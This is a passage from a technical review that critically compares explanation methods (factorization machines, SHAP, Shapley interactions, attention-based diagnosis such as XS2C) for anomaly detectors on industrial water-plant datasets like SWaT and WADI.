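4. Combine them into one score per device.
5. Repeat this at each of the 50 time steps after the alarm, and average the results.

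The fit in step 3 minimises

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{s=1}^{m} a_s(\hat{y}_s - y_s)^2 + \lambda_w \sum_i |w_i| + \lambda_V \sum_{i,f} |v_{if}|$$

where $y_s$ is the detector's output for copy $s$, $a_s$ is that copy's weight, and $v_{if}$ is entry $f$ of device $i$'s vector. The last two terms push unimportant weights towards zero. Both $\lambda$s are 1.

Adding up the pairs one by one would make the work grow with the square of the number of devices. An identity avoids this:

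$$\sum_{i<j} \langle v_i, v_j \rangle\, x_i x_j = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{f=1}^{k}\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_i v_{if}\,x_i\Bigr)^2 - \sum_i v_{if}^2\,x_i^2\Bigr]$$

The squared sum contains each pair's product twice and each device's own square once. Subtracting the squares and halving the result leaves each pair's product once. Both inner sums run over single devices rather than pairs, so evaluating the model takes about $kn$ steps for $n$ devices.

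For example, suppose a level reading L, a pump state P and a flow reading F have the values 1, 2 and 3, and their one-number vectors are 2, 1 and −1. The pair weights are then 2 for L and P, −2 for L and F, and −1 for P and F, so the product terms add up to 4 − 6 − 6 = −8. With the identity, the three products of vector and reading are 2, 2 and −3. The square of their sum is 1 and the sum of their squares is 17. Subtracting 17 from 1 and halving the result again gives −8.

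### From pair weights back to one score

To compare their explainer with methods that score single devices, Avdalović and colleagues add each device's pair weights to its linear weight:

$$s_i = \alpha w_i + \beta\,\frac{\bar{w}}{n\bar{W}}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\langle v_i, v_j\rangle$$

$\bar{w}$ is the average of the linear weights, and $\bar{W}$ is the average of the pair weights. The fraction rescales the pair sums so that their average equals the average linear weight. The two versions are FM(0.5), with $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, and FM(0.7), with $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.7$.

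The final result is therefore again a list with one number per device, and it has the familiar drawbacks. L's pair weights of 2 and −2 cancel, for instance. The formula as printed also includes the case $j = i$, in which a device's vector is multiplied by itself. That product does not appear in the fitted model and is not an interaction, but it can decide the ranking. Suppose the linear weights in the example are 3, 1 and 2:

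| | L | P | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear weight | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Pair sum as printed | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Score, FM(0.5) | 4.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Pair sum without $j = i$ | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Score, FM(0.5) | 1.5 | −1 | 5.5 |

The top device changes from the level to the flow. In the second version, the pair sums have a negative average, so the rescaling also reverses their signs.

The linear weights are hard to interpret too. L's weight of 3 is its effect per unit when the pump and flow readings are both zero. At the readings in the example, one more unit of L raises the output by only 3 + 2 × 2 − 2 × 3 = 1.

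Small noise makes it difficult to separate linear weights from pair weights. Around a single plant state, linear weights can reproduce everything a pair term does except the product of the two devices' noise. With a noise variance of 0.05, that product has a variance of 0.0025, one twentieth of the variance that a linear weight of the same size would produce. The estimated pair weights may therefore depend heavily on the penalty and on which copies the method happened to draw.

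### Results on SWaT and WADI

Avdalović and colleagues count 41 attacks on SWaT, 13 of them on several devices. Their LSTM detector caught 34 of the 41, including 8 of the 13. They scored only the detected attacks. Top-1 is the share of cases in which an attacked device ranks first, and Top-5 is the share in which one ranks among the first five.

| Method | AvgRank, several devices | Top-1 | Top-5 | AvgRank, all attacks | Top-1 | Top-5 |
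|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FM(0.5) | 0.154 | 25% | 35% | 0.341 | 6.8% | 18.4% |
| FM(0.7) | 0.155 | 25% | 35% | 0.338 | 6.7% | 18.5% |
| SHAP | 0.189 | 10% | 35% | 0.291 | 6.3% | 21.3% |
| LEMNA | 0.201 | 10% | 30% | 0.302 | 6.2% | 20.4% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0% | 25% | 0.359 | 0.0% | 10.2% |

On attacks with several devices, FM(0.5)'s AvgRank was 19 per cent lower than SHAP's and 23 per cent lower than LEMNA's. In a list of 51 devices, it was less than two places ahead of SHAP and less than one place ahead of LIME. An operator who checks the top five devices would have done equally well with SHAP.

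The clearest advantage is in Top-1, but it probably comes from very few cases. All the percentages for attacks on several devices are multiples of five, which would fit 20 manipulated devices counted separately. The 25 per cent would then be five devices, and SHAP's 10 per cent would be two. Even if SHAP's two were among the five, which would be the strongest evidence of a real difference, the methods would differ on only three devices. If the methods were equally good, all three differences would still favour the same one a quarter of the time.

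The two AvgRank columns also imply that the factorization machine did badly on SWaT attacks with one device. If every attack counts equally, the 26 detected single-device attacks have an AvgRank of about 0.40 with FM(0.5) and 0.32 with SHAP, a gap of about four places. Avdalović and colleagues nevertheless describe the factorization machine's performance on these attacks as strong.

That description fits WADI better, though not at the top of the list. The detector caught only one WADI attack on several devices, which Avdalović and colleagues left out as too small a sample, so these results cover single-device attacks only:

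| Method | AvgRank | Top-1 | Top-5 | Top-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FM(0.5) | 0.123 | 52.6% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| FM(0.7) | 0.122 | 56.1% | 74.6% | 75.0% |
| SHAP | 0.154 | 70.7% | 71.8% | 75.0% |
| LEMNA | 0.117 | 69.5% | 72.0% | 72.5% |
| LIME | 0.366 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

LEMNA, which has no pairwise terms, has the best AvgRank. SHAP and LEMNA rank the attacked device first far more often than the factorization machine does.

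### Did the pairs make the difference?

Fitting the same model to the same noisy copies with all vectors held at zero would show what the pairwise terms contribute, but Avdalović and colleagues do not report such a run. Setting $\beta$ to zero after the fit would not be enough, because the linear weights depend on which pair terms the model included.

Giving the pairs more weight, by going from FM(0.5) to FM(0.7), made AvgRank very slightly worse for attacks on several devices, from 0.1539 to 0.1549, and left Top-1 and Top-5 the same. Over all attacks, AvgRank improved from 0.3411 to 0.3378, so this gain must come from the single-device attacks. If the pair weights carried information about joint manipulations, one would expect the multi-device attacks to improve instead. But both changes are tiny, and the two versions are too similar to settle the question.

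LIME is another reason for doubt. It is purely linear, yet its AvgRank for attacks on several devices was better than SHAP's and LEMNA's. A lead of this kind can therefore arise without pairwise terms, for instance from how a method samples and weights its noisy copies. The factorization machine beat LIME as well, by a wide margin in Top-1, but this implementation of LIME was easy to beat. It never ranked an attacked device first on either dataset, and on WADI it placed the device in the top ten in only 2.5 per cent of cases, compared with the 8 per cent expected from a random order of 123 signals.

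Avdalović and colleagues attribute SHAP's weaker results to its focus on single features. But SHAP scores already include a share of every interaction, and the factorization machine also divides its pair weights among devices before ranking them. If the factorization machine did rank the devices better, the reason would be that it divides interactions differently or fits the data differently.

The labels do not answer the question either, because grouping attacks by the number of manipulated devices does not reliably separate out those in which the detector responded to a combination. When two devices are attacked, each false reading may add separately to the detector's error, without any interaction. A false level reading can also interact with the state of a healthy pump in an attack that the labels assign to one device.

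The comparison also leaves out the simplest baseline, which is to sort the devices by prediction error. In the earlier evaluation of 156 manipulations, this baseline beat both SHAP and LEMNA at the time of the alarm.

### The attack on two analysers

Avdalović and colleagues illustrate the benefit of pair weights with an attack on AIT402 and AIT502, two chemical analysers in neighbouring stages of SWaT. Their heatmap shows a strong weight for this pair, which they take as confirmation that the two analysers played a joint role in the anomaly. They add that traditional methods would probably miss it.

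The linear weights alone ranked both attacked analysers, AIT402 and AIT502, in the top three, along with the flow sensor FIT201, which was not a target. The heatmap adds a link between the two analysers, but the attack labels do not show whether the detector needed both false readings to raise the alarm.

A method without pairwise terms also found the same two analysers easily. Mishra and colleagues score one sensor at a time, and this was the only attack on several devices in which their top three included every target. At least one of the two analysers was in the top three throughout the attack. A better demonstration of pairwise terms would be an attack in which single-sensor scores miss one of the devices and the pair weights recover it.

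### Adding pairwise information to the same method

In *An Interpretable Method for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series Predictions*, Tang, Ding and Wang (2025) make a cleaner comparison by running their method with and without information about pairs. The method looks for a nearby normal state by changing a few readings at a time until the detector's error falls below the alarm threshold. It multiplies each reading by its gradient and chooses the readings with the largest absolute products. The full version also looks for readings strongly related to the chosen ones, as measured by mutual information, which captures nonlinear dependence, and by correlation at different time lags. The final list contains the four signals with the largest accumulated effect.

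| Share of abnormal samples | SWaT, without pairs | SWaT, with pairs | WADI, without pairs | WADI, with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked device identified | 97.4% | 95.8% | 78.2% | 79.0% |
| Detector accepts the changed state as normal | 76.3% | 96.7% | 47.6% | 60.8% |
| Direction of the change predicted correctly | 45.9% | 65.1% | 58.2% | 57.2% |

Pairwise information made it much easier to find a normal state but hardly changed how often the method found the attacked device. This may be because a detector classifies two coupled readings as normal only when they change together, while either one may be enough to point to the attack. On SWaT, the version without pairs identified attacked devices more often than any other method compared. On WADI, a version that used ordinary correlation reached 84.2 per cent, six points more than the version without pairs, so some kinds of pairwise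 information may help there.

These percentages overstate performance in practice. On SWaT, Tang and colleagues explain a detector that covers only part of the plant. Judging by their settings, it has about 14 signals, so a random list of four would include a given device 29 per cent of the time. They also count samples rather than attacks, so long attacks have more influence on the percentages. Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026) note in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* that a single SWaT attack makes up more than 40 per cent of the attack data.

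The comparison also concerns dependence between readings, not interactions in the detector, so two gauges on one tank would count as a strong pair.

DeepINT comes closer to testing interactions. Xu, Han and colleagues designed it in *Finding Component Relationships* (2024), partly because actuators are hard to explain, a problem also seen in the earlier evaluation of attacked pumps and valves. DeepINT searches for a normal reference state, scores single devices by their gradients, and then tests pairs of different device types with finite differences, much as the pairwise interaction formula does. Finite differences suit a pump better than gradients do, because a pump is either on or off and a tiny change in its state has no physical meaning.

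Xu and colleagues report that DeepINT improves interpretation accuracy on SWaT by 60 per cent over six other methods. But DeepINT combines the interaction test with its own reference-state search and gradient scores, so comparing complete methods cannot show how much of the gain comes from the pairwise terms.

### Redundant and joint causes in isolation forests

Shapley interactions can distinguish redundant causes from joint causes in a trained anomaly detector, at least when the data are simple. Visser, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025) show this for isolation forests in *Explaining Outliers using Isolation Forest and Shapley Interactions*. An isolation forest splits the data at random values of random features, and an unusual point ends up alone after fewer splits than a normal one. Because the detector consists of trees, TreeSHAP-IQ can calculate its interactions exactly.

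They built two datasets in which the outliers lie near $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$. In the first, all normal points lie near (1, 0), so either feature alone is enough to recognise an outlier. In the second, normal points also lie near (0, 0) and (1, 1), so each of an outlier's values is common and only the combination is unusual. Similarly, a running pump and a closed valve may each be routine, but not both at once.

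SHAP and DIFFI, an importance measure made for isolation forests, each gave the two features similar scores in both datasets. The k-SII pair score was negative in the first dataset, where either feature could cause the alarm, and positive in the second, where both were needed, so it distinguished the two cases. The test had only two relevant features, two irrelevant ones and a detector that made no mistakes, which is far from the conditions in SWaT.

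Visser and colleagues also tested whether interactions help find the right single features. They used 213 samples of glass, described by their refractive index and the concentrations of eight chemical components. In one class of outliers, barium and aluminium are known to be the relevant features. They measured performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that a relevant feature scores higher than an irrelevant one.

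| Method | Average ROC-AUC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of order 2 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| SHAP | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| DIFFI | 0.81 | 0.23 |

This is the best evidence so far that separating out interactions can improve the search for single causes. Redundancy may explain the improvement, since many of the strongest features had negative interactions. In the earlier OR alarm example, an order-2 explanation gives each device a score of 1, instead of its Shapley value of 1/2, and gives the pair a score of −1. Devices that could each have raised the alarm therefore move up the list. The same could happen in a plant with duplicate sensors, but Visser and colleagues did not use plant data, and their labels mark two relevant features but don't show whether they interact.

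### Is the reported pair the right one?

A method can find both attacked devices and still be wrong about whether they interact, so no test on attacked devices can check the pair itself. That requires data in which the true interactions are known. Oh tested established indices on known formulas with eight inputs and found that they are usually right about a single prediction. When he averaged the pair scores over 20 predictions, k-SII and his own measure ranked the real pairs first in every scenario and for every type of model, and TreeSHAP-IQ did the same for the tree models. Friedman's H-statistic also did so for random forests, but its precision fell to 54 per cent for boosted trees and 15 per cent for neural networks.

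Averaging over several moments of an alarm might therefore make pair scores more reliable in a plant too. The gain would probably be smaller, because Oh averaged over separate cases, while consecutive seconds of one alarm are nearly the same case. The choice of reference data would still matter. When Oh drew new reference samples ten times, the k-SII scores of the real pairs varied by about 31 per cent of their average. This variation rarely hides the real pairs when there are two among eight inputs, but it could do so more often in SWaT, which has 1,275 candidate pairs.

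For SWaT, Koistinen and colleagues come closest to checking the links between devices. Their detector is a neural network with attention, which weights each link between two devices by how much one device's data should influence the forecast for the other. After each alarm, they compared the strongest links with published descriptions of the plant. Of 20 alarms raised from sensor and actuator data, 15 pointed to an attacked device or one directly affected by the attack, and 12 had links that the researchers judged at least partly correct.

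These 12 cases are weak evidence that the links were right. A forecast can draw on two devices and simply add their effects, so an attention weight between them does not show that they interact. Koistinen and colleagues, who describe themselves as non-experts on the plant, judged the links themselves and did not check how many randomly chosen links would have seemed equally plausible. They had also given the network a rough map of the plant. Without it, the strongest links often connected pumps or valves that behave alike but are far apart and do not affect each other.

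Koistinen and colleagues also used a lenient standard for a correct result. In one attack on a level sensor, a pump and a valve, the detector named five devices, of which only the level sensor was a target. They counted the detection as correct and the links as partially correct.

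## Can an explanation name a broken relation instead of a device?

Pairwise terms describe how a detector combines two readings, not how one device physically affects another in the plant. A leaking pipe can disturb the readings of several flow and pressure sensors that all work correctly, and a list of devices has no entry for the leak. Ozgunay and colleagues therefore treat abnormal readings as symptoms and look for the fault in an influence between two measured quantities. Of the three diagnoses they have published with their method, XS2C, one convincingly identifies the broken relation, while the other two identify the right part of the plant but not the fault.

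### Conflicts and minimal diagnoses

XS2C takes its logic from consistency-based diagnosis, which Raymond Reiter set out in 1987. The theory starts from a description of how a system's components normally behave. A conflict is a set of components that cannot all be working normally, given the observations. A diagnosis is a set of components whose failure would make the description fit the observations, so it must include at least one member of every conflict. A diagnosis is minimal if no smaller set within it is also a diagnosis.

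XS2C treats the influences between devices as its components and draws them as arrows. Suppose a valve and the supply pressure both influence a tank's inflow, while the inflow and an outlet pump both influence its level. The inflow and level readings are abnormal, which makes them the symptoms, and the other three readings are normal. To build the conflict for a symptom, XS2C follows the arrows backwards from it, continues through other symptoms, and stops at the first normal device on each path.

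| Symptom | Conflict |
|---|---|
| Inflow | valve → inflow, supply pressure → inflow |
| Level | inflow → level, pump → level, valve → inflow, supply pressure → inflow |

The level's conflict contains every relation in the inflow's conflict, so one failed relation from the inflow's conflict is enough to account for both. The minimal diagnoses are "valve → inflow" and "supply pressure → inflow". Either failure would disturb the inflow and, through it, the level. A failure of "inflow → level" alone is not a diagnosis, because it would leave the abnormal inflow unexplained.

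If a chlorine reading is also abnormal and only a dosing pump influences it, every minimal diagnosis includes a second arrow, "dosing pump → chlorine". The two arrows are not a joint cause, because each explains different symptoms.

This logic alone can leave many candidates. If no symptoms influence one another in a loop, a minimal diagnosis contains one incoming arrow for each symptom whose sources include no other symptom. Three such symptoms with three incoming arrows each give 27 minimal diagnoses, so XS2C needs another way to rank them.

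### How XS2C ranks the candidates

XS2C's detector forecasts with attention weights. For each device, these weights, including one for its own past, add up to 1. The method has six steps:

1. For each device, train a small network to forecast its next reading from the recent readings of all devices, with a penalty that removes unhelpful sources. Draw arrows from the sources that keep the largest weights.
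2. Train the detector on normal data to forecast each device from its sources in this graph.
3. Count how often each device exceeds its own error threshold during the fault. Sort the counts and treat the devices above the largest gap as symptoms.
4. Retrain a copy of the detector on data from the fault, without changing the graph.
5. Run both versions on the faulty data and compare their average attention on each arrow.
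6. Find the minimal diagnoses and rank them by the average attention change of their arrows.

For an arrow from device $j$ to device $i$, the attention change is

$$\Delta\alpha_{ij} = \bigl|\bar\alpha_{ij}^{\text{fault}} - \bar\alpha_{ij}^{\text{normal}}\bigr|$$

where the bars denote averages over the fault period. The idea is that a broken influence no longer helps the forecast in the same way, so retraining should change its weight. This requires a strong fault that lasts long enough for the copy to learn from it.

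The graph limits which faults XS2C can name, because a diagnosis can't include an influence that step 1 leaves out. That step keeps a fixed share of the possible sources for every device, the top tenth for the Tennessee Eastman process and the top twentieth for SWaT. Each SWaT device therefore gets two or three incoming arrows, whether it depends on ten other devices or on none.

### Three diagnoses

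Ozgunay and colleagues report diagnoses for only two of their 20 Tennessee Eastman faults and one SWaT attack. These are the top-ranked diagnoses, with the attention change of each arrow:

| Fault | Top-ranked diagnosis | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the ratio of gases A and C in a feed stream | separator pressure → A and C feed flow (0.82); separator pressure → control setting for that feed (0.14); A feed → compressor work (0.04) | 0.33 |
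| Sticking valve for the reactor's cooling water | cooling water flow → reactor temperature (0.34) | 0.34 |
| SWaT valve MV303 held shut | P302 → DPIT301 (0.32); AIT501 → P301 (0.11); FIT501 → UV401 (0.10) | 0.18 |

The cooling valve is the convincing case. The next-best diagnoses have attention changes of only 0.15 and 0.14. The controller in this model sets the cooling water flow, so a sticking valve breaks exactly the relation between that setting and the reactor temperature. But a simpler explanation might have been enough, because a list of the three symptoms (reactor temperature, cooling water temperature and cooling water flow) would have led an operator to the same valve.

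In the feed-ratio case, none of the 33 variables measures the feed's composition, so no arrow can represent the fault. The diagnosis points to the right stream, but so do two of the five symptoms. The top three diagnoses differ only in which variable influences the compressor's work, with attention changes of 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01. Ozgunay and colleagues see the A feed in the top diagnosis as a sign that the method works, because the controller adjusts that feed to compensate for the fault. But the top diagnosis leads the second by only 0.02, which is weak evidence for this.

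In the SWaT attack, the closed valve, MV303, disrupted the backwash that cleans the filter. The largest attention change is on the arrow from the filter's feed pump to its pressure sensor. That is the right stage, but MV303 is not in any of the top three diagnoses. If any relation broke, it was the one between the controller and MV303, which no longer followed its normal cycle.

Ozgunay and colleagues judged these results by whether they made physical sense and agreed with earlier studies. They don't report a score across the remaining faults or compare their results with a list of devices sorted by error. In a tightly coupled plant, many wrong arrows near the fault would also look plausible.

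### Does attention explain a forecast?

XS2C ranks its diagnoses by attention, but researchers disagree about whether attention explains a model's output. *Warranted Attention* (2026) notes that a high attention weight indicates how much a model reads from an item, not how strongly that information supports a prediction.

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights largely fail as explanations. Across a range of language tasks, the weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, and very different weights could produce equivalent predictions. Serrano and Smith reached a similar result that year. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), they found that removing high-attention words often changed little, while removing low-attention words sometimes made the model fail badly.

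Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), accepting the weak correlation but rejecting the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had altered a trained model's weights separately for each text, without showing that any model would learn such weights. A prediction can also have more than one valid explanation, so a second set of weights does not refute the first. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention, the weights were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's.

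They then gave various weights to a simpler network that sees each word without its context. On film reviews, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) was 0.91 with the original weights, 0.86 with equal weights and 0.70 with the alternative weights. The original weights therefore contained information about which words mattered. On one of the four datasets, a set of medical records, the alternative weights worked just as well.

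The dispute is unresolved. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites a review that found the answer depends heavily on the task. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that most of the studies used one kind of text classifier.

Graph networks are closer to XS2C, and the answer depends on their design too. In *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, Shin, Li and colleagues (2024) weakened one edge at a time and measured the fall in the network's confidence. For a two-layer GAT, a type of graph network, on a set of linked scientific papers, this fall correlated at only 0.18 with the edge's average attention. The correlation rose to 0.85 when they multiplied the attention weights along each path to the output and added up the products. For a variant called GATv2,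 the same correction raised it only from 0.01 to 0.10. XS2C's detector computes attention much as GAT does, but in a single step, so it has no successive weights to multiply. Shin and colleagues tested only networks with two or three layers.

Even if attention explains a single forecast, a change in attention does not always mean that a relation in the plant has changed. Suppose a device has three sources with attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the first source stops influencing the device and its weight falls to 0, the other two might rise to 0.6 and 0.4, because the weights must sum to 1. XS2C would then record changes of 0.3 and 0.2 for two influences that are still intact.

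The problem is worse with duplicate sensors. The detector multiplies each source's readings by the same matrix and by that source's weight, then adds the results. If two gauges give identical readings, only the sum of their weights affects the forecast. Retraining could move a weight of 0.8 from one gauge to the other without changing the forecast.

Attention weights can also change by chance. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight more models from different random starting points. In a dataset of diabetes diagnoses, attention varied widely between these models for patients without the disease. XS2C could be checked in a similar way by retraining the detector on another stretch of normal data and measuring how much attention changes when nothing is broken. Ozgunay and colleagues do not report such a check, and they leave the effect of randomness in training to future work. Chance matters more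 when data are scarce, and the attack on MV303 lasted twelve minutes, or about 72 readings at one every ten seconds.

Koistinen and colleagues also use attention, but they do not retrain, so their links describe only how the detector made its forecasts. The best example is an attack that falsified the filter's pressure reading, DPIT301, and made the plant start its backwash repeatedly. The graph linked this sensor to FIT601, a flow meter three stages later. The link is physically real, because the backwash involves pumps in that last stage.

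However, FIT601 also appeared when the attack was elsewhere. When attackers switched on pump P102 in the first stage, the three largest errors were on FIT601 and two third-stage valves. Koistinen and colleagues still judged the causal relations correct, because the graph also linked FIT601 to P102.

Their detector also caught the attack on MV303, but only 18 seconds before it ended. In this case, simply ranking devices by error placed MV303, the closed valve, in the top three, while XS2C's top diagnoses did not include it.

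### Why prediction is weaker than physical cause

The arrows in XS2C's graph represent Granger causality, a concept from economics. Device A Granger-causes device B if A's past readings improve the forecast of B's future readings. Physical causation is stricter, because it requires that changing A while leaving everything else alone would change B.

Two devices can meet the first condition and not the second if they share a source. Suppose a pressure surge $u$ reaches a meter on one branch of a pipe after one time step, and a meter on another branch after three. Their readings are then

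$$A_t = u_{t-1}, \qquad B_t = u_{t-3} = A_{t-2}$$

A's past readings predict B perfectly, although nothing that happens on A's branch reaches B. If no sensor records the surge at its source, the graph will probably contain an arrow from A to B.

Granger causality can also miss real influences, such as the effect of a relief valve that never opened during the recording. If a cooling system keeps a reactor at a constant temperature, its influence is hidden too, because past cooling flows add little to the temperature forecast. The time scale also matters. For SWaT, XS2C looks back over four readings, or 40 seconds, but a controller may respond within a single ten-second reading and a tank may take many minutes to fill.

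Several of the SWaT arrows are hard to interpret as physical causes. Water flows from the third stage through the fourth to the fifth, but four of the five distinct arrows in the top three diagnoses point from a sensor in the fifth stage to a device in the third or fourth. Control signals might explain some of them, since a controller can act on equipment upstream. Ozgunay and colleagues instead interpret these arrows as the disturbance spreading downstream.

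Root-cause methods based on a causal graph go further and name the variable where the disturbance entered the plant. A common approach is to trace the abnormal variables back through the graph to the one furthest upstream. In a plant with feedback, that variable may reflect the controller's response rather than the fault.

Ozgunay and colleagues report that, for the feed-ratio fault, Liu and Jafarpour (2024) identified the flow of gas A in a separate feed as a root-cause variable, using a graph attention network combined with a Granger causality map. But the controller changes that flow in response to the fault, so an operator who inspected the A feed would find it working as intended. On the cooling valve, by contrast, the earlier root-cause studies agree with XS2C.

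A simulator lets researchers test an arrow directly. In the Tennessee Eastman process, they could change the separator pressure, hold the other inputs fixed and see whether the A and C feed responds. Without such a test, an attention change of 0.82 on that arrow shows that the detector now uses the pressure differently, but not that the pressure affects the feed.

### When the sensor itself is wrong

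XS2C assumes that all sensors work correctly. This is reasonable for a leak or a sticking valve, but many SWaT attacks replace a sensor's reading. In the earlier test where a false reading of 1,100 mm made the controller empty a tank, XS2C would probably mark the level as a symptom. It could then attribute the symptom only to influences between devices, such as "inflow → level", even if the pipes and the tank were sound. The operator would go to the right tank but look for a physical fault instead of a false reading. Ozgunay and colleagues suggest that a later version could detect faulty sensors from the weight given to a device's own past.

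Reiter's theory does not require this assumption, because it can treat a sensor as a component. This lets it work well with invariant rules, which are relations between sensors and actuators that always hold in normal operation. For example, a rule might be that a tank's level does not fall while its only outlet pump is off. If the level reading falls while the pump is reported off, the conflict is {level sensor, pump, tank}, because either the reading is false, the pump is running despite its reported state, or the tank leaks.

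Now suppose a second level sensor shows no fall. This breaks another rule, that the two sensors agree, and adds the conflict {level sensor, second sensor}. A fault in the first sensor is the only single fault that explains both conflicts, so the two broken relations together identify a device. The other minimal diagnoses need two faults, such as a leak and a stuck second sensor.

An invariant rule based on physics or the control program describes what an intact plant cannot do. If the rule is mined from data, it covers only what the plant has not done so far. In *System-Aware Contextual Digital Twin for ICS Anomaly Diagnosis*, Woo, Kim and colleagues (2026) value invariant rules for their explicit constraints, but object that rule sets are often hard to maintain and adapt poorly when the plant changes.

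Their own system, SCDT, learns a more flexible kind of rule. It groups normal data by the combined state of all actuators. For each group, it records the usual ranges of features such as a sensor's level, trend and variability, with separate ranges for different modes of operation. A window of 30 readings counts as normal if it fits one of these modes. An alarm therefore means that a sensor is behaving in a way not seen before for that combination of actuator states. A language model writes the diagnosis and decides whether to raise an alarm in unclear cases, such as when the normal data do not contain the current combination of actuator states.

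On SWaT, SCDT reached an F1 score of 0.89, compared with 0.84 for the best of ten other detectors. On WADI it found only 43 per cent of the anomalous samples. Woo and colleagues explain that dividing the data by actuator state left too few normal examples for many combinations.

These figures measure detection. For diagnosis, the SCDT paper gives a single example, in which attackers forced the inlet valve MV101 open until the first SWaT tank overflowed. SCDT detected that the tank level was abnormal for the current states of MV101 and pump P101, and flagged both devices as possible causes. Only MV101 was attacked, but a shortlist of two devices is still useful. Judging by its description and duration, this attack is the first in the SWaT log, for which Koistinen and colleagues' detector raised no alarm.

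A counterfactual explanation can also reveal a broken relation by showing how the readings would have to change for the detector to classify them as normal. Srinivasan, Ravi and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, tested this on 11 sensor signals from a truck. Their method selects the signals with the largest errors and adjusts only those until the anomaly score falls below the threshold.

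In one type of anomaly, signal 7 went flat while signal 8 continued to vary. The two normally have a median correlation of 0.99. The counterfactual restored the correlation to 0.93, although the method had no correlation target, so the detector had evidently learned how the signals move together. Srinivasan and colleagues concluded that the sensor for signal 7 was broken. A faulty device therefore caused the loss of correlation, which is the case that XS2C rules out.

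A counterfactual describes how the detector behaves, and an engineer has to infer the fault from it. The detector accepted 99 per cent of the counterfactuals for the truck as normal, but only about two thirds of those for a public dataset from a water-pump test rig. The truck data contained only two types of anomaly.

Shi, Srinivasan and Pashami apply a similar method to SWaT and WADI in *Counterfactual Explanation for Anomaly Detection using Graph Neural Network*. They select the sensors with the highest anomaly scores, add some of their neighbours in a learned graph, and change only those readings. Their explanations alter fewer than 6 per cent of the sensors, or about three of SWaT's 51 signals. But the graph only helps to choose the sensors, so each explanation is a short list of changed readings, and an engineer still has to work out which relation, if any, the changes restore.

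## How much interaction detail should an explanation show?

For a plant operator, the best-supported choice is a ranked list of about ten devices, with at most one or two pairs named beside it. Including pairs usually makes an explanation much more faithful than single scores alone, but larger groups are harder to estimate and read. We found no study in which plant operators used an explanation that shows interactions, so the evidence for including pairs comes from tests of models and studies of other users.

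### Three quantities that depend on the order

Discussions of a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity tend to merge three things. Faithfulness is how well the exact scores reproduce the model's output across coalitions. Estimation error is the gap between those exact scores and the scores the software computes. Reading effort is the work needed to read the result. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation's complexity as this effort rather than its length, although the formulas it collects from other papers mostly measure length.

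For SWaT's 51 signals, going from order 2 to order 3 raises the number of scores from 1,326 to 22,151, which can make the explanation unreadable. Larger interactions are also harder to estimate, as the checkerboard experiment showed, so an order-3 explanation that is faithful when computed exactly can be wrong in many details when estimated from a few thousand coalitions.

How much interaction detail a person needs depends on the task. Subhash and colleagues compare a patient who wants to reduce a heart risk with a scientist who studies a model of protein interactions. The patient will act on the list, so it needs to be short and free of false entries. The scientist has time to discard false entries from a long list but doesn't want to miss anything. An operator in the first minutes of an alarm is more like the patient, and an engineer reviewing historian data a week later is more like the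 scientist.

### Faithfulness by order

Muschalik and colleagues measured faithfulness at every order from single scores up to the full set of interactions. They used the weighted squared error that Faith-Shap minimises, with KernelSHAP's weights multiplied by $d$, but gave the empty and full coalitions a weight of 1 instead of a very large one. To make different applications comparable, they report the error as an $R^2$, which is usually defined as 1 minus the ratio of this error to that of the best constant prediction. $R^2$ is 1 for a perfect explanation and negative for one that does worse than a constant.

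Adding pairs to single scores brought a large gain in the machine-learning applications tested, and k-SII, which is recommended as a default, showed this gain consistently. Pairs were not enough where larger interactions dominated. In a synthetic game with one interaction, low-order explanations were less faithful when that interaction was larger. These results have no sampling error, because computing interactions up to the highest order requires the value of every coalition. An explanation of the same order estimated from a sample of coalitions could do worse.

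The invented alarm that needs four abnormal devices shows how badly a low order can fail. With the same weights, its $R^2$ is:

| Order | Scores | k-SII | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −2.52 | −2.52 | −2.52 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.37 | −0.17 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 14 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Single scores do much worse than a constant because they predict a partial alarm for every partial coalition, and none occurs.

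Raising the order does not always help. Muschalik and colleagues note that only the indices that minimise this error must improve with each order, while k-SII and Shapley-Taylor need not. Suppose any one of ten devices can raise an alarm, and all ten are abnormal. Shapley values give each device 0.1, so they predict an output of 0.5 when five devices are abnormal, but the true output is 1. Shapley-Taylor of order 2 gives each device 1 and each pair −0.2, and so predicts 5 − 10 × 0.2 = 3. Its total weighted error is 84.9, compared with 17.4 for the Shapley values alone. k-SII's error also rises slightly, to 18.2, while Faith-Shap's falls to 6.3. Software that adds pairs to a list should therefore check that they improve the fit for that alarm.

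*HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) explains how a learning algorithm's performance depends on its hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that someone chooses before training. Many higher-order interactions existed, but an explanation of order 3 was sufficient, with an $R^2$ close to 1.

That result may not apply to alarms. One of their value functions defines $v(S)$ as the best performance achievable by tuning only the settings in $S$, so it can never fall as $S$ grows. But a detector's error can fall when a reading is added to the coalition, as it does when two flow meters on one pipe rise together.

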